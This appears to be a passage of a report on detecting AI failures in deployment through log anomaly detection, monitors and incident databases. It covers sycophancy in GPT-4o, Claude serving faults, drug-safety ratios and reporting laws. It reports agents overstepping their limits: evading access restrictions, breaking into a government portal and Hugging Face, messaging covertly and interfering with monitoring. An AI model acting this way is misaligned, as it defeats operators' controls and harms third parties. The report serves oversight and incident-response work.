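- when they fixed the detector, its threshold and the definition of "new", and when they first saw the results
- how many sessions the detector flagged, how many people read, and how many of those were false alarms
- how a simple rule, such as flagging the longest sessions, did on the same data
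- for each new failure, the date the detector first flagged it and the date a person first reported it
- the lowest prevalence the search could have detected, with the recall this assumes and the evidence for that recall

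## How failures in real deployments were first noticed

Companies seldom publish when a detector first flagged a failure and when a person first noticed it. But several have described failures in enough detail to compare what failed, what trace it left, who or what detected it first, and how long that took. The cases are not a representative sample, because companies choose which failures to write about and can't write about those nobody noticed.

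### Incidents in Microsoft's AI cloud services

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence, including the figure of 38.3% for incidents that people reported. It used incidents from Microsoft's internal database, dated June 2020 to February 2024, that either belonged to a generative AI service, such as Azure OpenAI, or had a word such as "GPT" in the title. Incidents that were still open were left out. The study compared the remaining hundreds of thousands of incidents with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services.

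| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate, in the study's own units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

"People" here means engineers as well as customers, so 38.3% is not the share of customer complaints. Excluding false alarms raises the figure to about 39%.

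The small number of different monitors may help explain the gap. In the AI services, each monitor that raised an alarm accounted for about four incidents on average, compared with 1.3 elsewhere, so the alarms came from a fairly small set of checks. Chen and colleagues say that many of these checks were adapted from ones built for other kinds of cloud service. One of their examples raises an alarm if more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour, but a fluent wrong answer counts as a successful call.

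Chen and colleagues also sorted a smaller set of severe incidents by hand. In 14.5% of these, the service returned a reply without an error, but the reply was bad or a content filter had malfunctioned. The rest were failed deployments and slow or unavailable services. The researchers say users often reported the bad replies, but they don't break down the 38.3% by type of fault. The gap between 38.3% and 13.7% could therefore also reflect how new the services were, since 45.9% were still in development or preview.

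The figure has two further limits for someone looking for new failure modes. An incident reported by a person need not be new, because a customer can report an ordinary outage before a monitor reaches its threshold. The study also covers only incidents that a person or a monitor noticed, so monitors caught at most 61.7% of all incidents, and probably less. Still, the study shows that a company with extensive monitoring relied on people to notice more than a third of its known AI incidents.

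People's reports also took longer to resolve. Monitors sent 90.7% of their incidents to the right team on the first attempt, while 14.3% of the AI incidents people reported had to change teams. A monitor's alert often came with diagnostic data and a link to instructions. A detector that flags an unfamiliar failure can't supply instructions, but it can attach the sessions, the software version and the time the pattern began.

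### Eight failures compared

The next table compares eight failures at OpenAI and Anthropic using the same four questions. The second column is partly inference, because the companies describe behaviour in more detail than they do log fields.

| Failure | Trace in the logs | Who or what noticed first | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters its users (April 2025) | More praise and agreement in much of the traffic | Expert testers, before release | 3 days from the start of the release to recognition |
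| Some Claude requests go to the wrong servers (August 2025) | Worse replies from one group of servers | Users | 30 days to the first fix |
| Claude inserts stray characters (August 2025) | Thai or Chinese characters in English conversations | Not stated, but users' reports led to the investigation | 8 days to the fix |
| Claude picks very unlikely words (August 2025) | Words that the model itself would rate as improbable | Anthropic for one model, users for another | About 10 and 18 days to the fixes |
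| ChatGPT keeps mentioning goblins (from November 2025) | A few words become more frequent, mostly under one setting | Users and a researcher | Weeks to the first count, about four months to the first link with the cause |
| A long-horizon model evades restrictions (2026) | Further attempts after a blocked action | Not stated | Not stated |
| An agent enters an Australian Medicare portal (June 2026) | Repeated blocks, then access | Not stated | Not stated |
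| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face (July 2026) | Messages between agents that should be isolated, then unusual activity on Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face's anomaly detection, for the break-in itself | At most 5 days for Hugging Face, 8 for OpenAI |

In the first five cases, which concern the quality or manner of replies, people either noticed the problem first or prompted the investigation. Users quickly noticed changes that were obvious and affected many conversations, but were slow to notice those that affected fewer than 1% of requests. Anomaly detection found the problem first only in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI's open-ended audit also found calculator hacking, but in a test run after the model's release.

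The judgements below about whether a detector could have found each failure earlier are inferences from the published accounts, not test results.

### Changes in a model's manner

Before the full release of the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users, whose ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI acted on the users' response and began the release on Thursday, 24 April 2025. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

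The trial's ratings were weak evidence because the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that rewarded the model in training. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings is likely to do well in a trial that counts them, whether or not its advice is good.

An anomaly detector could probably have found this change before release, because OpenAI's trial had two versions in use at the same time. Clustering the replies from both and looking for clusters that were larger under the new version would very likely have revealed the increase in praise and agreement. Scoring single sessions after the release would have worked much less well, because flattery was normal by then. The comparison would also have listed many harmless changes in style, and the favourable ratings would have made it easy to mistake flattery for one of them. It would mainly have given the testers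 a measurement to weigh against those ratings.

The second change in manner was harmless, but OpenAI documented it unusually well. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked that the check include those words. It showed that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%.

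OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time. Staff and users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis compared groups of conversations. Users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy" received 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, but these contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of the traffic. This led OpenAI to a reward signal for the Nerdy personality that tended to favour answers with creature words. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and employees who tested it noticed the same habit immediately.

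A detector could almost certainly have caught this failure earlier. The first count depended on a researcher who happened to suggest the right words, but a program can compare the frequency of every word before and after a launch. Suppose "goblin" had appeared in 1 in 10,000 replies before the launch, and the 175% increase took it to 2.75 in 10,000. In a million replies from each period, the word would appear in about 100 before the launch and about 275 after. Chance could not plausibly explain that difference, even after a Bonferroni correction for 100,000 different words. With only 100,000 replies from each period, the counts would be about 10 and 27, and the probability of such a rise by chance would be about 0.004, far above the corrected threshold of 0.0000005.

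Finding the word early would not have shown whether it mattered. OpenAI already had the 175% figure and set it aside. If it had split the count by personality then, it might have found the cause months earlier, because it eventually traced the cause from the word's concentration in one personality setting.

### Three overlapping faults in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the software and hardware that serve Claude, not in the model itself. On 5 August 2025, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer inputs, which gave worse replies. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

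Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code. The other came from a hidden bug in the software that prepares the model for Google's TPU chips, and could remove the most probable next word from consideration. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers made the first fault much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped on the 29th, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the change.

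Several things hid the faults. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also kept engineers from reading the conversations they needed to reproduce the problem, because users had not submitted them as feedback.

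The stray characters are the clearest case in this section for an anomaly detector. A Thai word in an English conversation about tax is extremely improbable under any baseline built from normal replies, and even a simple count of character sequences would give it a high score. A detector running on the replies could probably have raised an alarm within hours instead of days, even though nobody had anticipated the fault. Anthropic has since added a test for this now-known fault to its release process, checking for unexpected characters.

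Detecting the misdirected requests would have depended on the log recording which server answered each one. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 1% of normal replies and 2% of replies from the wrong servers. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall share would rise only from 1% to 1.008%, which nobody would notice. But among a million requests, the 8,000 sent to the wrong servers would receive about 160 thumbs-down instead of 80, and a comparison by server would show the difference. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so Anthropic would have had to count affected users as well as messages. The comparison needs only ratings and server names, so engineers would not have had to read private conversations.

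The third fault was the hardest to find by hand because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the result could change when engineers switched on their debugging tools. An anomaly detector might still have caught it by using a correctly working copy of the model to calculate how probable each word was in a sample of replies. Words with a probability near zero would have pointed to an error in how words were selected. This check takes extra computing power, and the sample would have to include enough faulty replies. Anthropic has not published how common they were.

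Amazon's and Google's platforms offered the same models but did not have the second and third faults. If Anthropic had comparable records from those platforms, the records would have been a natural baseline for those weeks.

### Agents that went beyond their permissions

During limited internal use, OpenAI staff testing a long-horizon model told it to post its results only on Slack, an office chat service. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, then published the results on GitHub, a public site for code. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but people working on the same public benchmark had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. OpenAI says it could find such problems because access was limited and monitored. It does not say whether software, an employee or an outsider noticed first.

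OpenAI's earlier models usually stopped when they met such a restriction, so repeated attempts after a block were unusual by comparison. A detector trained on the order of events in earlier models' runs could plausibly have raised an alarm during that hour. It would need to examine specifically the steps after a block. Otherwise it would flag nearly every run, because this model's runs are much longer than the earlier models' runs.

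In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines reportedly got past repeated access blocks and entered non-public areas of an Australian government statistics service, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms. The entry is dated 18 June 2026. Australian officials said that the agent had opened non-public files and written files to an internal server, and that they knew of no access to personal Medicare information. OpenAI notified the government, which suggests, but does not prove, that OpenAI noticed first. A visitor who is refused many times, gets in and then writes files would be unusual in the logs of most statistics websites, so either OpenAI or the government could probably have detected this quickly. Without a date of discovery, nobody can tell whether an anomaly detector would have caught it sooner.

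Hugging Face and OpenAI have both published accounts of the intrusion at Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its anomaly detection found the attack first. Language models sort the company's security records to separate real signals from daily noise, and a combination of signals revealed the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the other dates in the table, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds the alert of 27 June.

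| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a message for other agents on an internal OpenAI service |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees such messages, and agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the evaluation can continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the service fails, then repairs it and resumes the evaluations |
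| 11 July | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, which it had detected earlier that week |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for its credentials to be revoked and was told they already had been. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites unnamed people familiar with the investigation, who said OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained.

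OpenAI began investigating eight days after the break-in and nearly eight weeks after one of its teams saw the first signs. A detector on the internal service could probably have flagged the messages in May, since agents that are supposed to work alone have no reason to write to one another. It is much less certain that this would have prevented anything, because staff let the evaluation go on after the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. The leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know about the message board, although colleagues had seen the activity in May. OpenAI has since introduced clearer rules on who must respond to such alerts and who can stop a run. After the attack spread through its systems over a weekend, Hugging Face also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day.

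OpenAI also says its current monitoring of models' chain of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Such monitors already covered many training runs and most internal coding work in July, but not these evaluations. The estimate probably overstates how well the monitors would find unknown failures, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve their recall for this sort of behaviour.

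In another case, outsiders may have noticed the problem before OpenAI did. Fortune (2026) reports that accounts apparently belonging to OpenAI's agents set up a message board on a German wiki. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or organizations linked to OpenAI, and researchers inferred that employees had found out and shut the agents down.

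### When a monitor catches everything that employees report

In March 2026, OpenAI published results from an LLM judge that monitors the coding agents its own employees use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the judge reads each session within 30 minutes of its end, including the chain of thought and tool calls, and looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's rules. In five months, it read tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by staff deliberately trying to provoke failures. No real session triggered an alert of the highest severity.

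There were about 1,000 alerts in at least 20 million sessions, or at most one in 20,000, so people could review them all. Some alerts also led to improvements. In one session, an agent that had been denied access tried several ways around the restriction, and OpenAI's own instructions turned out to have encouraged this. After the company changed them, similar incidents became less frequent.

OpenAI also says that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, along with others that might have gone unnoticed. This is good evidence that the monitor rarely misses the kind of failure that employees notice and report, but its strength depends on the number of reports, which the article does not give. If there were ten, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the monitor catches at least about 74% of such failures. With 100 reports, that figure would be about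 97%.

Even if the monitor caught every failure that employees reported, we would learn almost nothing about the failures that both missed. Suppose that the agents caused 100 failures, of which 60 were conspicuous and 40 looked like routine work. Employees report 20 of the conspicuous ones, and the monitor flags all 60 but none of the others. The monitor has caught everything that employees reported, but its recall is only 60%. A capture-recapture estimate of the total number of failures would be 60, which leaves out the 40 that looked routine.

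Employees and an AI judge could plausibly miss the same failures. An employee who accepts an agent's work has no reason to report it, and the judge may also consider that work normal, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when an agent copied an existing repair routine. The monitor covered more than 99.9% of the traffic, but almost 20,000 of the 20 million sessions could still have gone unmonitored. An agent could also interfere with the monitoring, as some of OpenAI's agents later did.

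OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure how many failures the monitor misses in open-ended real use. In a separate test, the monitor caught every attempt by an agent to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI notes that this test was easier than real use in several ways. Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions would reveal mainly common failures. An anomaly detector could choose other sessions for reviewers to read, such as those that the judge passed but that differ most from earlier work on similar tasks. Any failures among them would be ones that both the monitor and the employees had missed.

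## Linking log signals with a curated incident database

A retailer that has confirmed its false refunds knows how often they occur in its own sessions, but not whether other retailers have the same problem. Its log also won't show what happened to a customer who was counting on the money. Incident databases can help with both because they collect reports about many companies and often describe the harm. But they contain far fewer failures than logs do, and their reports usually include little about the cause.

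### What the two main databases collect

Most reports that people submit to the AI Incident Database are news articles, but some are academic papers, court filings or social media posts. Editors group reports about the same event under a single incident. They define an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. Contributors don't have to prove the harm. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) notes that a plausible argument for it is enough.

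*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) explains two related terms that the database also uses. A variant is an event whose causes, harms and AI system resemble those of an incident already listed. If a second shop's agent announced refunds that the shop never paid, editors could list that case as a variant of the first shop's. An issue is a harm that has not yet occurred or that nobody has yet detected.

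The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor largely without human editors. A news service supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system has directly or indirectly led to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. A near miss can therefore be an incident in the AI Incident Database but only a hazard in the OECD's monitor.

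*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD database held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The OECD database probably doesn't cover six times as many events. Its software groups articles only if they appear within four days of each other, so a report on a later court case can become a second incident. It also includes articles about general trends. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for cases of self-harm involving chatbots in the United States, they found 85 matching entries for 2024 and 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, four individual cases remained.

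### What reaches a database, and what reaches a log

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter an incident database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognize it as an AI failure and record it. The record has to reach a person who reports it, the report has to reach the database, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. Because the probabilities multiply, a harm with an 80% chance of passing each filter has a 26% chance of passing all six, while a harm with a 50% chance at each has a 1.6% chance. The first harm is therefore about 17 times as likely to appear in the database.

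Sudden, dramatic harms to English speakers who can attract attention enter an incident database most easily, such as when a chatbot's shocking reply spreads on social media. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalizes certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Nobody has the money to challenge it, no journalist writes about it, and eventually the lender replaces the model. The retailer's false refunds would also be unlikely to enter the database, since few journalists would write about a missing 40 euros.

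Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four people had submitted about half of the AI Incident Database's 657 incidents by May 2024. The most common sources were American and British news outlets. In 2023, editors began recording official responses from developers and operators, but Richards and colleagues found one for only 5.8% of the incidents added since then. They accept the criticism that news reports rarely contain enough technical detail for other developers to avoid the same mistake, and argue that the database is more useful for studying how companies and the public react to failures.

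Unlike an incident database, a deployment log includes sessions that no journalist would write about, along with all the sessions in which nothing went wrong. So the operator can calculate what share of sessions failed, which nobody can do from a database of incidents alone. The AI Incident Database, for example, more than doubled in size between May 2024 and mid-2026, but this could reflect more dangerous systems, wider use of AI or more press attention.

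Mengesha and colleagues show how much the number of uses matters in their study of chatbots and self-harm. They looked for cases in which a person in the United States sought support about self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot encouraged the thoughts or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, which suggests that chatbots were becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues then estimated the number of conversations:

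| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which people sought such support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% |

The estimated number of harmful replies rose, but the share fell by almost half. The absolute figures are doubtful because they combine OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent with its results on especially difficult conversations, which probably produce more bad replies than average ones. The estimate also relies on the assumption that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in their estimates, they found only a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation fell. The calculation was possible only because OpenAI had published figures from its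 own records.

Logs also have two large gaps. An operator's log covers only that operator's system, so the retailer can't tell whether its failure comes from its own refund tool or from a model that hundreds of other shops rent. A log also usually ends before all the harm has happened. If a customer misses a rent payment because the refund never came, the chat transcript will contain the friendly conversation about the kettle but not the missed payment. Families, courts and journalists find out about such consequences, and an incident database can include their accounts.

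### Using past incidents to search the logs

An operator can use the databases without submitting anything to them. For example, the AI Incident Database lists a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its website chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount once he had travelled. The retailer could turn this case into a test by asking its own agent whether a customer can claim a discount after paying. If the agent invents a policy, the retailer has found this kind of failure before a customer encounters it.

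The retailer can also search its log for sessions that resemble the incident. A language model can write several short exchanges in which an agent misstates a refund policy, and the retailer can search for sessions whose embeddings are close to theirs. These exchanges make better queries than a news report, which contains names, quotations and legal background that no chat would include. If 40 past incidents are relevant to shops and the retailer reads the 15 closest sessions for each, it will read 600 sessions, which takes two weeks at the earlier budget of 300 a week. This search finds known kinds of failure, but some may be new to the retailer.

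The databases can also help reviewers judge whether a finding is new. Editors of the AI Incident Database do a closely related task by hand when they match new reports to existing incidents. Russo and colleagues tested a program for this matching, using 3,805 reports about 815 incidents from an October 2024 copy of the database. They left out issues because these don't refer to past events.

The program joins the title and description of each report, removes uninformative characters and very common words, and turns the text into an embedding. It does the same for each incident. It then compares the report's embedding a with each incident's embedding b by their cosine similarity:

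cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The value is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The program ranks all incidents by this value, and an editor looks at the top of the list. Russo and colleagues trained the embedding models on 75% of the data, used 12.5% to check the models' settings, and tested them on the remaining 475 reports.

| Method | Reports with the right incident in the top three |
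|---|---|
| Standard keyword search (BM25) | 58.4% |
| Keyword search with added queries from a language model | 70.4% |
| Best model that reads the report and the incident together | 66.6% |
| Best embedding model, titles only | 77.2% |
| Best embedding model, titles and descriptions | 98.2% |

The best embedding model usually ranked the right incident first. Description length made little difference. When Russo and colleagues trained the model on increasing amounts of data, added in date order, accuracy rose from 92.1% to 95.3%, although it dipped to 88.3% along the way. The model is a very useful tool for an editor who receives another article about a known event.

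The test is much weaker evidence that the program could identify whether a retailer's failure is new. Every report in the test belonged to an incident on the list, so the program never had to recognize that a report had no match. The incidents averaged almost five reports each, so the model had probably also trained on other articles about many of them. Two articles about one event also share names, places and dates, whereas the retailer's false refunds share none of these with a similar failure at another shop.

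A fairer test would remove some incidents from the list, submit their reports as new, and count how often the program still returns a close match. The retailer could also improve its comparison by using structured descriptions for both texts, listing what the tool returned, what the agent told the customer and who lost what, so that company names matter less. The Air Canada case would probably still rank high for a false refund, since both concern an agent that wrongly promised a customer money. A reviewer would have to notice that Air Canada's agent misstated a policy while the retailer's misreported a payment, and that these need different repairs.

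A good match in the incident database shows that someone has already reported the failure, but finding no match is little evidence that the failure is new, because most failures never reach a database.

### Turning a finding into a database entry

An entry in an incident database should describe a failure that reviewers have confirmed and that harmed, or nearly harmed, at least one person or organization. A high anomaly score is not enough to justify a submission. The false refunds qualify for the AI Incident Database because customers lost money, and the loss would presumably count as harm to property under the OECD's definition. If the retailer had discovered the mistake and paid everyone before customers noticed, the failure would have counted as a near harm in the AI Incident Database and a hazard under the OECD's definitions.

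It is less clear whether 50 false refunds count as one incident or 50. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated failures among the open problems of incident reporting. Fifty entries would make one minor fault look like many separate failures, while a single entry without a number would hide its extent. The retailer should therefore submit one entry and state how many sessions and customers it covers.

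Prevalence also needs a denominator. The 50 false refunds a month are 0.005% of all sessions, 0.25% of sessions where the agent announced a refund, and 2.5% of the 2,000 sessions where the refund tool returned an error. The last figure is the most useful to another shop with the same agent, because if that shop's refund tool fails ten times as often, it should expect about ten times as many false refunds per session. The retailer should report all three figures, along with the period covered, how it counted the false refunds, and the uncertainty.

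Sidhu and colleagues propose a report template that suits findings of this kind. Reporters can mark entries as known, estimated or unknown, and add details in later reports. The template also has reporters describe what the system did, separately from any explanation. The invented record below follows this template, with extra rows for prevalence, evidence and related incidents.

| Field | Entry |
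|---|---|
| Report type | Initial |
| Title | Shop's support agent announces refunds after the refund tool reports an error |
| Start | 1 September 2026, the day of a model update (known) |
| Detection | 21 September 2026 (known) |
| End | 30 September 2026, when the shop changed the tool's error message (known) |
| What the system did | The agent called the refund tool, received an error, and told the customer that the money was on its way |
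| System | Customer support agent, release 4.2, with permission to look up orders and pay refunds |
| People affected | 46 customers confirmed, about 50 estimated (95% interval 46 to 70) |
| Harm | Financial: a delayed refund of about 40 euros each. The shop has since paid the 46 confirmed customers. Further consequences unknown |
| Prevalence | About 50 in 1,000,000 sessions, 20,000 refund announcements or 2,000 refund-tool errors, from 1 to 30 September |
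| How the shop counted | Reviewers confirmed 45 of 60 sessions that a monitor flagged, and found one more in a random 400 of the other 1,940 sessions with a refund-tool error |
| Suspected cause | The error message began "Refund request received". In 200 replays with this message, the agent announced a refund 11 times. In 200 with a plain message, it never did |
| Evidence | Trace of one replay with a fictional customer, both error messages, and the monitor's rule |
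| Related incidents | Air Canada's chatbot misstated a discount policy. Similar loss, different cause |

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, found that neither the AI Incident Database nor AIAAIC, a similar collection, had fields for the software version, the cause or the severity of an incident. Until the databases add such fields, the retailer can put this information in the description.

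The replay solves most of the privacy problem, because the retailer can attach a complete trace that contains no real customer's data. It should not attach a real transcript with the name blacked out, because an order number, an unusual product and an exact time can together identify someone. Sidhu and colleagues cite studies that recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data. If the retailer can't reproduce a failure, it can describe the session in its own words, round the amounts and give the week instead of the day. It should keep a private list that links the entry to the original sessions, so that an authorized investigator can check the claim.

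### A ratio from drug safety

Once a database has enough reports that name the software version, its editors can look for anomalies in the reports themselves. Drug regulators have long done this with the proportional reporting ratio, which compares how often a problem comes up in reports about one product with how often it comes up in reports about all the others.

Suppose the retailer's agent is a commercial product that many shops use, and a database holds 1,060 reports about it:

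| | Mention refunds | Mention other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Other versions | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio is:

PRR = (12 / 60) / (20 / 1,000) = 0.20 / 0.02 = 10

The share of reports that concern refunds is ten times as large for the new version. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from about 5 to 19, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Under a common rule in drug safety, a ratio counts as a signal if it is at least 2, rests on at least three reports and passes a simple statistical test. The refund reports easily meet all three conditions.

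The ratio doesn't account for the number of sessions, so a ratio of 10 doesn't mean that the new version fails ten times as often. The next table shows the same 1,060 reports under two possible patterns of use.

| Sessions on the new version | Sessions on other versions | Refund reports per million sessions, new version | Refund reports per million sessions, other versions | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
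| 2 million | 100 million | 6 | 0.2 | 30 times as many on the new version |
| 60 million | 50 million | 0.2 | 0.4 | Half as many on the new version |

In the second row, the new version produces fewer refund reports per session than the old ones. Refunds dominate its reports only because customers report so few other problems. Someone who has only the database can't tell which row is true, but the company that sells the agent could find out by counting sessions in its logs.

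Those are still rates of reports, not of failures. Suppose false refunds occur in 50 of every million sessions on the new version, as at the retailer. With 2 million sessions, there would be 100 false refunds, and the 12 reports would cover 12% of them. With 60 million, there would be 3,000, and the reports would cover 0.4%. The operator can get the number of failures only from the log, and only if they know what to count. The ratio can suggest what to look for.

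### What happened when drug safety and aviation combined the two

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has both kinds of evidence. Doctors and patients can voluntarily report side effects, and manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. The FDA's Sentinel system searches insurance claims and medical records, which also cover patients who took a drug without any trouble. These claims and records are the equivalent of the deployment log.

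The blood thinner dabigatran shows why the FDA needs both. After approving it in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding, which made the drug look worse than it was. Doctors may have been more likely to report bleeding with a new drug than with warfarin, an older blood thinner whose risks they knew well. In 2012, the FDA used Sentinel's pilot version to compare new users of the two drugs and found that bleeding in the gut or brain was roughly twice as common with warfarin.

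That comparison did not adjust for differences between the patients, so it wasn't conclusive either. The FDA later studied more than 134,000 older patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme, and adjusted for such differences. It reported in 2014 that dabigatran users had fewer strokes and less bleeding in the brain than warfarin users, but more serious bleeding in the gut. The risk was real but smaller than the reports had suggested, and it had not shown up in the first count in the records. An AI operator could make the same mistake if it compared a new version used mainly by experienced customers with an old one used by everybody, without adjusting for that difference.

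Sentinel also lets insurers and health systems share evidence without sharing records. They keep their own data, run the FDA's query on it and return the results. AI operators could use this approach for a failure listed in an incident database. Each would run the same check on its own log and publish only the number of sessions and the number of failures.

In US aviation, crews file voluntary reports about safety problems, many of them through a system that NASA has run since 1976. Airlines separately analyse data from aircraft recorders, such as speed, altitude and warnings. The recorders show what an aircraft did on every flight, while crews can explain in their reports what they saw and why they acted as they did. Since 2007, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) programme has combined the two sources across airlines.

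One of its early studies examined terrain warnings, which alert pilots that they are too close to the ground. Data from several airlines showed that the warnings clustered at certain places in Northern California, and the FAA reviewed the minimum altitudes and routes there. A single warning could have looked like one crew's mistake, but the pattern across airlines suggested a problem with the design of the airspace. Similarly, false refunds at one shop may look like a local fault until other shops using the same agent find them too.

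These precedents support combining the two sources, but they don't show how much doing so would improve AI safety. Commercial flying has become much safer for many reasons, including better aircraft and training. Richards and colleagues also point out that AI incident databases lack aviation's specialist investigators and cover many different industries. A regulator can define a bleed or a terrain warning in advance, but it is harder to do this for a new kind of failure in a conversation.

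### Who has to report, and when

Most AI operators have no legal duty to report failures of this kind. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. According to Sidhu and colleagues, these include deaths or injuries from a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and unauthorized access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury. Even if no harm results, a developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to evade its controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases catastrophic risk. Log analysis is probably the most likely way to discover such deception.

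New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses California's definition. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" involving high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine (Article 73), and general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55). A serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

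The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had moved the start of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so few reports under it are likely before those dates.

US agencies have chosen voluntary guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published on 16 October, describes ten practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies add that some may also suit companies that deploy them. NIST sets technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA) handles electronic intelligence, and CISA is the civilian cybersecurity agency. The document calls AI "super intelligence" because a recent executive order requires federal agencies to use that term, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA,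 CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

NIST, the NSA and CISA define a control incident as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that compromises the operator's rules, controls or security measures. A near-miss is an event that falls short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that companies should share both kinds of event with NIST and the NSA, inform the public as early as feasible where appropriate, and meet any legal duties to report cyberattacks.

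| Rule | What companies report | Deadline | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | High-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
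| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents with general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Without undue delay | In force since August 2025 |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Control incidents and near-misses | None | Voluntary |

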